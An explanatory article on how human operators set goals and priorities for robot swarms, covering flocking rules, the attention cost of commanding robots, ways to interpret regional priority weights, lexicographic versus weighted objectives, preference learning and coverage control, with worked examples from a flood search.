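# How People Set Goals and Priorities for Robot Swarms

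## Why swarms are steered by coarse commands

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local rules, with no controller directing each one. Each robot's next action depends only on its own state and what it can sense or receive from its surroundings and the nearest robots. The group may spread out, gather or travel together even though no robot stores a description of that pattern. Researchers call the pattern emergent behaviour. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) uses emergent behaviour to distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems, whose members have explicit goals, make plans and can take on different roles. Engineers like the swarm design because the group survives the loss of a few robots and the same rules can run on a larger group.

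Most swarms are meant to run by themselves, but many still have an operator, a person who gives the swarm commands while it is working. According to Kolling and colleagues, an operator can notice when the automatic behaviour is failing, know things the robots cannot sense, and pass on a change of aim partway through a mission. The commands are usually coarse. An operator marks an area to search, tells the group to spread out, or gives one district more weight than another, and the robots follow their own rules for the rest.

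### Flocking

The standard example of a local rule comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path, which would have been tedious and error-prone. A scripted flock would also have been hard to edit, since turning it for a few seconds meant reworking every path. He instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules. In descending order of priority, a boid avoids collisions with nearby flockmates, matches their velocity, and stays close to them. Boids that start near one another soon head the same way at about the same speed.

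Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, write a version of these rules as a single update, which in simplified notation is

v′ = v + s·S + a·A + c·C

Here v is a boid's current velocity and v′ is its next one. S points away from the boid's neighbours, A is the neighbours' average velocity minus the boid's own, and C points from the boid to the neighbours' average position. The numbers s, a and c weight these three terms respectively. Only boids within a fixed radius count as neighbours, so a boid's next velocity depends only on local information.

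In an early version of Reynolds's program, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so a widely scattered flock converged on that point all at once, unlike real birds. When boids were attracted only to their near neighbours, the motion looked right, and a flock could also split around an obstacle and continue as separate flocks. This splitting made the animation more realistic, but it would be a problem for an operator who needed the group to stay together.

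Reynolds also added what he called a migratory urge to direct the flock. The program passes a direction or target point to every boid, and each boid turns gradually towards it while still obeying the other rules. One value can steer any number of boids this way, but not precisely, and Reynolds said he spent a lot of time on flocks that didn't go where he wanted.

The same thing works on real aircraft. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small quadrotors outdoors near Bordeaux. Each drone responded to its two most influential neighbours, and two numbers, or gains, set how strongly it moved towards them and how strongly it aligned its heading with theirs. With the alignment gain at 0.075 the drones formed a loose cluster with no common heading. At 0.4 they flew as an aligned school.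 Changing that one number took the whole group from cluster to school in about 5 seconds, and back again in about 15. (The rules were local but the hardware was not quite: the drones' controllers sent their commands through a ground station.)

In the team's simulations, twenty drones needed a much stronger alignment gain than ten to reach the same degree of order. Sending the gain value takes the operator the same effort for any size of group, but its effect depends on the group's size.

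### What it costs to command robots one by one

Kolling and colleagues argue for coarse commands using O(n), a computer science notation for work that grows in proportion to the size n of a problem. They apply it to the operator's attention, with n as the number of robots.

When robots work independently, each searching its own patch, every robot needs the same attention in turn. The operator's work is therefore O(n), and twice as many robots need twice the attention or a second operator. When the robots must cooperate and the operator has to manage the cooperation by hand, the work grows faster than n, because each added robot brings new dependencies on the others. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) repeats a well-known example in which two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the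 box straight.

An operator can draw a region on a map and order the group to search it. This takes one action whether there are five robots or five hundred, written O(1), provided the robots can avoid collisions and divide the area among themselves without help. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) presents a system in which the operator draws a target distribution on a touchscreen, and the drawing is the same for any number of rovers. The rovers exchange their past paths and work out their own movements so that the team converges to that distribution.

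A related measure, fan-out, puts a number on the ceiling for individual control. Let neglect time be how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time how long it takes to instruct it. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can go 50 seconds without attention and takes 10 seconds to instruct, one person can run six of them. Better autonomy and quicker commands raise that number, but any given robot and task has a limit, and a swarm of hundreds is far beyond it.

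The O(1) argument has limits, and Kolling and colleagues acknowledge some of them. Operators on complicated missions tend to split a swarm into parts with different jobs. With k parts the work is at best O(k), and worse if the parts interfere with each other. The argument also leaves out the effort of monitoring, so an operator who can command a hundred robots with one gesture cannot necessarily keep track of them all. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. People answered less accurately when the group had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do much of this monitoring.

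Coarse commands also limit what the operator can control. A command whose length does not depend on the number of robots cannot specify a separate action for each one. The robots' rules, which somebody wrote beforehand, determine whatever the command leaves out.

Armed forces are now funding systems that make this trade because controlling each machine individually takes so many people. Even the smallest military drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (March 2026). The UK government's *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations* describes a 2025 trial in which one operator controlled three air and land vehicles. By September 2026 the British Army had a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft and had finished eight weeks of experiments with it, according to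 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), with more trials planned into 2027. Two industry groups had supplied competing control systems. The brigadier in charge of the army's capability plans described true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups", a description that focuses on how people command the robots, with little about how the swarm works internally. In June, British, American and Australian soldiers had also tried swarm tactics on Salisbury Plain, launching up to six drones together to scan designated zones, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian news report.

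Eight pilots could fly eight aircraft, so trials of this size do not test whether one person's workload stays constant as the group grows. Better evidence on scale comes from an older trial, the last field experiment of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in November 2021. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles there, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They add that their system is more accurately described as a multi-robot system than as a swarm in the strict sense.

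### Four kinds of control

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of steering a swarm into four types:

- The operator switches the swarm from one behaviour to another, for instance from dispersing to gathering at a point, choosing from a library that the designer has prepared.
- The operator changes a parameter of the behaviour that is already running, such as the alignment gain in flocking.
- The operator alters the environment, usually a virtual one. A beacon, for example, is a marker on the map that changes the behaviour of robots that come near it. Its effect belongs to a place and lasts, whereas an order to switch behaviour takes effect wherever the robots happen to be.
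- The operator steers one or a few robots as leaders, and their movement spreads to the others through the ordinary local rules.

Real systems mix these approaches. One early design in the survey let an operator mark regions as "hot" or "cold" to hint to nearby simulated aircraft whether they would find targets there. Whether an aircraft followed the hint depended on a setting called conformity. Kolling and colleagues classify the design as control through parameters, but it looks at least as much like a change to the environment, because each mark belongs to a place and affects any aircraft that flies near it. The mark is also an early priority signal, a command that gives one region or task more importance than another. No user study accompanied the design.

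Most commands to swarms also specify geometry, as *Fluidic Body* (2026) points out. The operator gives the swarm a shape to hold or a place to reach, but seldom the reason for going there.

### From intent to behaviour

Between what a person wants and what a swarm does there are several translations:

intent → command → group objective → robot objective → behaviour

Intent is the outcome the operator wants, including the conditions nobody thought to mention. The command is what the operator transmits. The group objective is the quantity the swarm as a whole should maximise or minimise, and the robot objective is the quantity or rule a single robot uses to choose its own action. Behaviour is what the robots then do.

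Each step from a command to the robots' behavior can lose some of what the operator meant. A command leaves out conditions that seemed too obvious to state. Turning it into a group objective means choosing one exact meaning where several were possible. A single robot usually cannot compute the group's score from what it senses, so its own objective has to be a local substitute. Physical conditions can then change how the swarm behaves. In simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, the swarm changed from a loose cluster to an aligned school at alignment gains between 0.05 and 0.075. Outdoors, with wind and radio delays, the change happened between 0.1 and 0.2. A gain of 0.1, which gave steady aligned flight in the simulator, put the real drones at the edge of the unstable range.

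Different people also make different translations. CPSwarm's *Final Vision Scenarios and Use Case Definition* (2018), from a project that built design software for swarms, lists more than a dozen roles. Three matter most here: the customer, who owns the problem; the designer, who decides how many robots to use, of what kind, and how they behave; and the operator, who directs the swarm once it is running. One person can fill more than one of these roles, but often they are different people who rarely or never meet.

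CPSwarm gives the example of a power plant that needs protection against intruders. A mission planner, who works between the customer and the designer, turns that need into an approach, which is to survey the whole area. The planner also writes a success condition, which software engineers can later turn into a fitness function, a score that an optimisation program uses to improve the robots' rules. The success condition may already fail to capture what the customer needs. If it mentions only coverage, a swarm can get a perfect score by surveying every square metre on schedule and still miss an intruder who walks in just after it has passed. The operator on duty can redirect the robots but cannot easily change what they were built to optimise.

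In a smaller example, an emergency coordinator is responsible for finding people stranded in a flooded town. The designer who wrote the drones' rules some months ago is not there. The operator has ten drones and a map, on which they mark three regions of equal area, giving A a weight of 3, B a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1.

Those weights make up a priority map, a function φ that assigns a weight to every point in the working area. φ equals 3 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C. Because the regions are the same size, A holds half of the total weight, B a third and C a sixth. The command consists of three outlines and three numbers, and it would be no longer for a hundred drones. It doesn't specify how many of the ten drones should go to A, how long they should stay, or whether C can wait until the others are done.

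## What "this region matters more" can mean

A priority signal like the flooded town's 3, 2 and 1 could mean at least six different things:

- Share of robots: half of the drones go to A, a third to B and a sixth to C. That makes 5, 3.3 and 1.7 drones, or 5, 3 and 2 in whole drones.
- Share of time: the drones may move around, but together they spend half of their flying time over A. Ten drones have 600 drone-minutes in an hour, so A gets 300, B 200 and C 100.
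- Order of service: all ten drones search A first, then B, then C.
- Weight on losses: failing to find somebody in A is three times as bad as failing to find somebody in C, and the drones should keep the total expected loss as low as possible.
- Deadline: the drones must finish A by a certain time, for instance before the water reaches the upper floors.
- Hard prohibition: the drones must stay out of a region, whatever they could gain by entering it.

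The choice affects how long somebody on a roof in C waits for a drone. With a share of robots, two drones are over C from the start. With a share of time, all ten could arrive for the last ten minutes of the hour and C would still get its 100 drone-minutes. With an order of service, C gets no drones until A and B are done.

Rescuers care about deadlines because the chances of survival often fall quickly with time, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996). If A holds the most people and C will be under water in 20 minutes, the drones should probably start in C, but the operator can't express both A's importance and C's urgency with one weight per region.

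Weights can also determine the order in which regions are searched. Suppose the drones search one region at a time, and each region adds a penalty equal to its weight for every minute it waits. If all regions take equally long, searching them in descending order of weight gives the lowest total penalty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies this result, a case of Smith's rule from 1956, to a person answering questions from several AI agents. When durations differ, the rule ranks regions by weight divided by duration, highest first. If A took 60 minutes, B 20 and C 10, A would come last despite its weight, because the drones could finish both B and C in half an hour.

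### Ranks, amounts and bans

An ordinal priority gives only the order of the regions. A cardinal priority also gives amounts, so that 3 means three times as much as 1. Land search teams have struggled with this difference for decades. In *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) reviewed for the US Coast Guard how search and rescue (SAR) planners decide where a missing person is likely to be. In a method from 1976, each planner divides 100% among the segments of the search area, and the team averages the results. A planner who gives one segment 40% and another 20% means that the first is twice as likely. Later methods used letters or phrases such as "very likely", partly because planners found it hard to make many percentages add up, but these grades didn't show how much likelier one segment was than another. A scheme from 1994, the Sector Ladder,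 used no numbers and listed segments in order of priority. Cooper and colleagues expect it to give worse searches than necessary in almost every case.

A ranking is enough to decide the order of service, but not to set shares or losses. The weights 100, 2 and 1 rank the regions exactly as 3, 2 and 1 do, but proportional shares would put 9.7 of the ten drones in A.

Even exact weights are ambiguous if the regions differ in size. Cooper and colleagues point out that a planner who calls two segments "very likely" could mean that each has the same total chance of containing the person, or the same chance per square kilometre. The regions in the flooded town are the same size, so both meanings give the same result. If C were three times as large as A, a weight of 1 at every point would give C the same total as A. If the operator meant 1 as C's total, each square kilometre of C should count for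 a ninth as much as one in A.

Some interfaces treat a ban on entering a region as a very low weight, which doesn't guarantee that robots stay out. The touchscreen in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* lets an operator draw regions that the rovers should explore and regions they must avoid. The software assigns 1 to regions to explore, 0 to regions to avoid and 0.5 to everything else. It then rescales the map, and the rovers try to spend time in each area in proportion to its value. Briefly crossing a forbidden region therefore adds a small error, which better coverage elsewhere can outweigh. That may be fine if the region is an empty field. If it contains a device that disables robots, which is one of the system's own examples, the operator needs a rule that rejects every route through it. The system already uses a separate path planner to avoid obstacles, and that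 planner could enforce bans too.

### Weights on losses

The loss reading needs some mathematics, because the weights alone don't determine the allocation. Suppose that n drones sent to a region fail to find a person there with probability exp(−n/k), where exp is the exponential function. The number k describes how hard the searching is. Sending k drones leaves a 37% chance of missing the person, so a larger k means that each drone searches less effectively. The group objective is to minimise

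3·exp(−n_A/k) + 2·exp(−n_B/k) + 1·exp(−n_C/k), with n_A + n_B + n_C = 10

Adding a little more search effort to region i, whose weight is w_i, reduces the loss at the rate (w_i/k)·exp(−n_i/k). If that rate were higher in A than in B, moving some effort from B to A would help. At the best allocation the rate is therefore the same in every region that gets any drones. Call it λ. Setting (w_i/k)·exp(−n_i/k) = λ and taking logarithms gives

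n_i = k·ln(w_i) + c

where c is the same for all three regions. Since the drones must add up to ten, c = (10 − k·ln 6)/3. If this comes out negative, C gets nothing and the other two regions divide the drones by the same rule.

| Reading | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Loss weights, k = 2 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Loss weights, k = 5 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| Loss weights, k = 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
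| Strict order, at the start | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The operator gives the same command in every row. At k = 5, C gets almost no drones, and if the split must use whole drones, the best one is 6, 4 and 0, which leaves C with none.

This happens because the value of adding a drone to a region depends on how much the region has already been searched. The first drone in A is worth three times as much as the first drone in C. Each further drone in A is worth less, and the next one matches the first drone in C only after A has received k·ln 3 drones, which is 2.2 when k = 2 and 5.5 when k = 5. If k is small, drones search well and A is soon nearly finished, so the rest can go elsewhere, but if k is large, as it might be in fog, A takes most of the group before C becomes worth visiting. No value of k gives exactly 5, 3.3 and 1.7, so proportional shares are never the best answer to this loss problem.

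This result is familiar from search theory. The field began in the US Navy during the Second World War, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) recounts, and the Coast Guard's planning software still relies on it. In that paper's two-region example, the more likely region gets all the effort up to a threshold, and the regions split any further effort equally. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) describes the general rule as putting effort wherever the current rate of return is highest. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) proves that when searching is equally effective everywhere, extra effort spreads evenly over the area already searched. So if three more drones arrive when k = 2, each region gets one, because the weights of 3, 2 and 1 no longer affect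 how new arrivals are divided.

The formula assumes that somebody knows k, and it ignores interference between drones in a crowded region.

### Hard cases

A flood changes during the search, which makes the interpretations differ even more. Suppose the drones have finished A. If the weights set shares of robots or time, A still has half of the weight, so it still gets half of the effort. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications*, a command stays in force until the operator sends another, so rovers keep returning to regions they have already covered. If the weights set the order in which regions are served, the drones move on to the next region, but only if the designer has defined "finished".

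Under the loss reading, searching a region lowers its weight. Cooper and colleagues recommend multiplying the old weight by the chance that the search missed the person. After the k = 2 allocation, A's weight falls from 3 to 0.34, B's from 2 to 0.34 and C's from 1 to 0.34, so the three regions now matter equally. The total has dropped from 6 to about 1. If the weights stand for where one missing person might be, the search had an 83% chance of finding that person. When it fails, the operator may want to ask whether the map was right. Many planners would rescale the weights to add up to 100% again, but Cooper and colleagues advise against this because it destroys information. The rescaled map shows a third in each region, just like a map of three equally likely regions that nobody has searched yet.

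Suppose the drones can't reach A, perhaps because of power lines. A fixed share would leave five drones waiting at its edge, and a strict order could leave all ten there. *Scale-Invariant Specifications* guarantees that rovers will eventually visit a blocked region, but only if a clear path exists. The loss reading works better once the software has information about the obstruction. A drone that can't search A reduces no loss there, so at k = 2 the formula assigns 5.7 drones to B and 4.3 to C.

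Operators can also create the impossibility themselves. *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising robot fleets, gives the example of an operator who demands that a task be completed at once while restricting the only robot able to do it. The software detects the contradiction, identifies the missions or robots involved, and prompts the operator to revise the request before it plans again. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) instead lets robots fall short of a task by a measured amount, so the optimiser can always find a solution. That seems sensible for an ordinary priority but would be wrong for a ban, because it would let robots enter the banned region.

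A newly reported region D, with a weight of 3, causes a different problem. It raises the total weight from 6 to 9, which cuts A's proportional share from 5 drones to 3.3 even though the operator hasn't changed their mind about A. In one simulation in *Scale-Invariant Specifications*, the robots found a site with a higher value than the regions the operator had drawn, so they spent less time in those regions. Under the loss reading with k = 2, A, B and C each lose 1.1 drones to D. C loses the largest fraction of its drones, since it had only 2.1. With a strict order, D ties with A and someone has to break the tie.

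Two operators may also use different scales. One gives A, B and C the weights 3, 2 and 1. The other, who scores out of ten and worries most about C, gives them 3, 6 and 9. The operators rank the regions in opposite orders, but the sums are 6, 8 and 10, so C wins because its supporter uses bigger numbers. If each operator's weights must first add up to 100%, the regions tie at a third each. However, percentages don't show overall urgency, so an operator who considers all three regions desperate would submit the same percentages as one who considers none of them urgent.

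The operators could also merge their plans instead of their maps. Hong considers two maps of the same two regions. One gives a 99% probability that the target is in the first region, the other gives 17%, and the 99% map counts three times as much. For ten drones and k = 1, the best plan for the merged map sends 5.6 drones to the first region, while an average of the two separate plans sends 6.5. Hong shows that averaging plans can give a better real chance of success than merging maps. In this example it does so only if the target is in the first region, which the operators don't know when they have to choose.

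Some recent methods avoid averaging. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), each user marks an option as wanted, unwanted or neutral, and an algorithm weighs the users' arguments and selects one preference. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses good-or-bad labels from several users and compares methods that learn a separate hidden description of each person.

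### Weighted sums against strict order

Researchers who assign tasks to robot teams usually choose between a weighted sum and a lexicographic order. Under a lexicographic order, the planner compares plans on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. *Stable Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Systems with Lexicographic Preferences* (2025) applies this order to sets of tasks. A robot that ranks task A above B and B above C prefers A alone to B and C together. A weighted sum with weights of 3, 2 and 2 would favour B and C.

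Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, explain the difference as an exchange rate, since in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one objective always offsets a loss in another. Their delivery robot should keep off lawns unless the only alternative is a curb it can't climb. A fixed weight might get this right on a short route and wrong on a long one, where the lawn costs add up to more. In navigation tests over 60 delivery trips, their strict ordering followed the preferences substantially better than tuned weighted sums. On a robot-arm benchmark where the costs stayed on a similar scale, a well-tuned weight did just as well. Both tests used single robots, but scale should matter at least as much for a swarm whose regions and numbers keep changing.

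Weights can imitate a strict order if they are far enough apart. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard method, which makes each rank's weight B times the next one's for some large B. With B = 100, the weights for the flooded town would be 10,000, 100 and 1. In that paper's tests, B = 2 was enough. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) calculates the smallest weight that guarantees completed work always outweighs travel costs. This requires knowing how large the travel costs can get, which is easier for a day's repair jobs than for a flood.

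Weighted sums also miss some sensible compromises, as *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes in its review of the methods. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. An operator might well want the middle plan, but no pair of weights gives it the highest weighted total.

A strict order can also leave B with no drones. In the exponential formula, another drone in A always reduces the risk there slightly, so a rule under which nothing in B can make up for any loss in A would keep all ten drones in A permanently. Jia and How avoid this kind of problem by setting a tolerance, so that options close enough to the best on one objective are then compared on the next. The operator could accept a 5% chance of missing someone in A. Reaching that level takes six drones when k = 2, leaving four for B. When k = 5, it takes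 fifteen, five more than the operator has.

Multi-robot systems from the past year or so use both approaches. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025), robots find collision-free paths while putting one objective strictly before another, such as safety before energy. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) infers the order of priorities from the robots' surroundings, plans for each robot separately, and then adds constraints wherever the plans conflict. *FLEET* (2025) mixes the two approaches. Its scheduler uses weights to trade finishing time against an even workload, but whatever the weights, it keeps tasks in their required order and gives robots only jobs they can do.

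*MATE-BT* (2026) shows how weights can unintentionally act as a ranking. Its software scores each pairing of a robot and a task by the task's importance and the robot's capability. It then assigns robots in order of score, up to a cap for each task. If all ten drones are equally capable, every pairing with A comes before any pairing with B, so A reaches its cap first. Weights of 300, 2 and 1 would give the same result as 3, 2 and 1, and the caps decide how many drones each region gets.

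Most of these planners compute the assignment centrally, so they apply more directly to coordinated robot teams than to swarms in the strict sense.

### Learning the weights from people

Many operators can point to the regions they care about but can't give them reliable weights. *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith, 2021) describes a program that infers the weights from the user's choices. The user sees two sets of routes for the whole team and picks the better one. Each answer rules out the weights under which the rejected routes would have scored higher. The next question compares the preferred routes with a new set. To choose that set, the program looks for remaining weights under which the preferred routes would fall furthest short of the best available, then shows the best routes for those weights. The search for a worst case comes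 from earlier work by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, and *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) had already kept the last preferred option in the next question. Because people make mistakes, the program also allows for some wrong answers.

The program learns how much each region matters and how quickly repeat visits lose value. Each repeat visit is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it. The loss formula works the same way, with each additional drone in a region worth 0.61 times the previous one when k = 2 and 0.82 times when k = 5.

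On a map of 17 protected coastal areas with two robots, the learned routes collected 95% of the value of near-optimal routes after 20 questions. The best competing method of choosing questions reached 82%. After 12 questions, the program did as well as a planner that had the exact weights but didn't know how fast repeat visits lost value. Exact weights weren't enough to plan the best routes, for the same reason that weights of 3, 2 and 1 don't determine an allocation until someone specifies k.

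These users were simulated, and they picked the better of two random plans 84% of the time. Wilde and colleagues also gave distant regions higher weights, because with random weights the robots often did nearly as well by treating every region equally. The method should therefore help most when an operator cares about places that are inconvenient to reach. An operator could more easily make twenty comparisons while preparing for a mission than during a rescue.

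*CRED* (2026) used human participants to test learning from comparisons. Its navigation task set a penalty of 5 for each unit of asphalt crossed, 2 for grass and 0.1 for concrete, and the instructions told participants which surfaces to avoid. The researchers therefore had a correct answer to check against, but participants were expressing preferences they had just been given. That is probably easier than working out how much one flooded district matters compared with another.

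Learned preferences still need a weight relative to the task. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) trained a swarm of uncrewed surface vessels on both task reward and learned preference. With a preference weight of up to 5, the vessels followed the preferences better and did the task about as well as before. At 25 and above, task performance fell to 0%. Even compliance eventually declined for one of the two preferences examined.

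Corrections are another source of information, since an operator who redraws a region has in effect compared two plans. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses both the content and the timing of a correction. It treats the corrected behaviour as better than the behaviour it replaced, and draws further comparisons from what the robot was doing leading up to the correction. Timing would be harder to interpret with a swarm, because an operator who corrects the drones over C after five minutes may have been content with them until then, or may have been watching A instead.

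## Turning a priority map into movement

The robots need a rule that turns the weights of a priority map, φ, into movement. Most methods belong to one of two families. Coverage control places the robots so that important points have a robot nearby, and they stop once in position. Ergodic control keeps the robots moving and makes the time they spend in each region proportional to its weight. The two can distribute robots differently on the same map. If regions A, B and C are equal in size and have weights of 3, 2 and 1, coverage control puts about 42% of a large swarm in region A, while ergodic control spends 50% of the swarm's time there.

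### Coverage control

Cortés, Martínez and colleagues (2002), in *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks*, set out the standard form of coverage control. Their robots carry sensors that work less well at a distance, such as microphones listening for a sound. The group objective is to minimise

H = Σ_i ∫_{V_i} ‖q − p_i‖² φ(q) dq

Here p_i is the position of robot i, q is a point in the working area, and V_i is the part of the area that robot i covers. Each point contributes its squared distance from its robot times its weight, and H is the total over all points. A point 200 metres from its robot contributes as much as four equally important points at 100 metres.

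If the robots' positions are fixed, the cost is lowest when every point belongs to the nearest robot. This divides the area into Voronoi cells, whose borders run halfway between neighbouring robots. If the cells are fixed instead, the cost is lowest when each robot stands at the centroid of its cell, which is the average position of the cell's points, weighted by φ. In a square cell 1 km wide, with a weight of 3 in the western half and 1 in the eastern half, the centroid lies 375 metres from the western edge. With equal weights, it would be at 500 metres.

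The robots therefore follow a simple rule:

velocity of robot i = −k(p_i − c_i)

where c_i is the centroid of the robot's cell and k is a positive number that sets how fast it responds. The cells change as the robots move, and so do the centroids, so each robot keeps recalculating. The total cost never rises along the way. Moving a robot towards its centroid lowers the cost even if the cells stay as they were, and redrawing the cells can only lower it further. A robot at distance d from the centroid of a cell with total weight M saves M·d² by going there. Cortés and colleagues prove that the robots converge to arrangements in which each one sits at the centroid of its own cell. In their simulation, 32 vehicles spread themselves around a single peak in the map.

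A robot can work out its cell without knowing where every other robot is. Another robot at distance d can only take over points more than d/2 away. So the robot looks for neighbours within some radius, computes its cell from their positions, and widens the radius until it is at least twice the distance to the cell's farthest corner. Robots beyond that radius can't affect the cell. The method also works when robots move at different speeds or get late information about their neighbours, and when a robot fails, the cells around it grow to fill the gap. Each robot needs to know φ within its own cell, so an operator who draws a new map still has to get it to every robot.

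Under this rule, the robots stop once each is at its centroid, even if a different arrangement would have a much lower cost. Cortés and colleagues warn that the wrong number of robots can end up at each peak of a two-peaked map. The result depends on where the robots start, and *Guaranteed sensor coverage with the weighted-D² sampling* (2014) points out that there is no guarantee of how close its cost comes to the lowest possible.

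Suppose the map covers two equally important islands of the same size, far apart, with zero weight on the water between them. Eight of the ten drones start over the western island and two over the eastern one. Each drone's centroid is on the island where it started, so none ever crosses. By the approximation in the next subsection, the objective that the drones minimize is about 56% higher than it would be with five drones on each island. An operator who saw the imbalance could fix it by sending three drones across, but redrawing the same map would change nothing.

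Kosonen (2025) writes that coverage algorithms for human-swarm monitoring still mostly use Voronoi cells, and describes operators adding and removing areas of interest as conditions change.

### Why three times the weight does not bring three times the robots

Under coverage control, the number of robots in a region is proportional to the square root of the region's weight, so a region with three times the weight attracts only about 1.7 times as many robots.

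To see why, take a region of area S and weight w with n robots in it. Each robot looks after an area of about S/n. In a compact cell, the average squared distance from the centre is proportional to the cell's area (a sixth of the area for a square, slightly less for a hexagon). The region's cost is therefore roughly proportional to

w·S²/n

When regions are equal in size, adding a robot to one of them reduces the cost at a rate proportional to w/n². As with the loss weights, this rate is the same in every region at the best allocation, so n² is proportional to w, and n is proportional to √w.

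The square roots of 3, 2 and 1 are 1.73, 1.41 and 1, so A, B and C get about 42%, 34% and 24% of the robots, or 4.2, 3.4 and 2.4 of the ten drones. The same argument works point by point on a smooth map, where the density of robots is proportional to √φ. The argument requires many robots, with cells much smaller than the regions, so for ten drones the figures are only a guide.

The result comes from quantisation theory, which studies how to represent a continuous range of signals with a limited list of values. Each value corresponds to a robot. The move-to-centroid rule is a version of an algorithm that Stuart Lloyd devised for the same problem. In D dimensions, the robot density is proportional to φ raised to the power D/(D+2), which is a square root on a plane. For drones spread along a river, where only one dimension matters, it is a cube root, and the split becomes 39%, 34% and 27%.

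By this measure, dividing the drones in proportion to the weights works no better than dividing them equally. The sum of w/n over the three regions is 1.80 whether the regions get 5, 3.3 and 1.7 drones or 3.3 each. The square-root split lowers it to 1.72. Proportional and equal shares tie for any weights on regions of equal size, because each extra drone in A helps less than the one before, while the points in C end up far from any drone.

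An operator who wants the robots to divide 3:2:1 should send weights of 9, 4 and 1. The split also depends on area. If the weights at each point were 3, 2 and 1, and C were three times as large as A or B, C would get 49% of the robots, A 28% and B 23%.

The square root results from the designer's choice to square the distances, which the operator may never hear about. Cortés and colleagues allow other penalties, including one based only on the point farthest from any robot. That version does not use φ and suits situations where nobody knows what matters. The table shows how the same weights divide a large swarm under different objectives, with ergodic control for comparison.

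| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted distance (share of robots) | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Weighted squared distance (share of robots) | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Largest distance, ignoring weights (share of robots) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ergodic control (share of time) | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The heavier the penalty for long distances, the more evenly the robots spread.

This also makes it harder to check whether a swarm's distribution matches a map. The obvious method is to divide the area into cells, compare each cell's share of the robots with its share of the weight, and add up the differences to get a score from 0, a perfect match, to 2. *Quantifying Robotic Swarm Coverage* (Anderson, Loeser and colleagues, 2019) shows that this score depends heavily on the size of the cells. One cell covering the whole area always scores 0, while with very small cells the score approaches 2 wherever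 the robots are. On a uniform map of 900 cells, ten drones in ten different cells score 1.98 however well they are spaced.

Anderson and colleagues instead replace each robot with a smooth blob as wide as the area where it can do its job, then compare the sum of the blobs with the target density. Their measure changes whenever a robot moves, and they work out the best score a given number of robots can reach. The target density still has to be the right one. In coverage control, the best arrangement has a density that follows √φ, so a swarm that has found it would look wrong when compared with φ itself.

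### Maps that change while the robots move

Operators keep changing the map by dragging a region across the screen or following a moving crowd with a finger, and robots using the move-to-centroid rule then lag behind. Under this rule, a robot's speed is k times its distance from the centroid, so it can only keep moving if it stays some distance away. If the centroid moves at 1 metre per second and k is 0.5 per second, the robot settles 2 metres behind it.

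Lee and Egerstedt (2014), in *Multi-Robot Control Using Time-Varying Density Functions*, correct for this by adding the centroid's own velocity to the robot's. That would be enough for a robot alone, but a robot's centroid also shifts when its neighbours move, because the border between them shifts. The exact correction accounts for every robot's effect on every other, and it requires a central computer to invert a matrix that covers the whole team. Lee and Egerstedt approximate the inverse by the first two terms of a series. Each robot then needs information only from the robots in adjacent cells:

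velocity of robot i = v_i + Σ_j (∂c_i/∂p_j)·v_j, where v_i = ∂c_i/∂t − k(p_i − c_i)

The quantity v_i combines the centroid's movement due to the changing map with the pull towards the centroid. The sum over the robot and its neighbours adds the effect of their movements on the robot's centroid.

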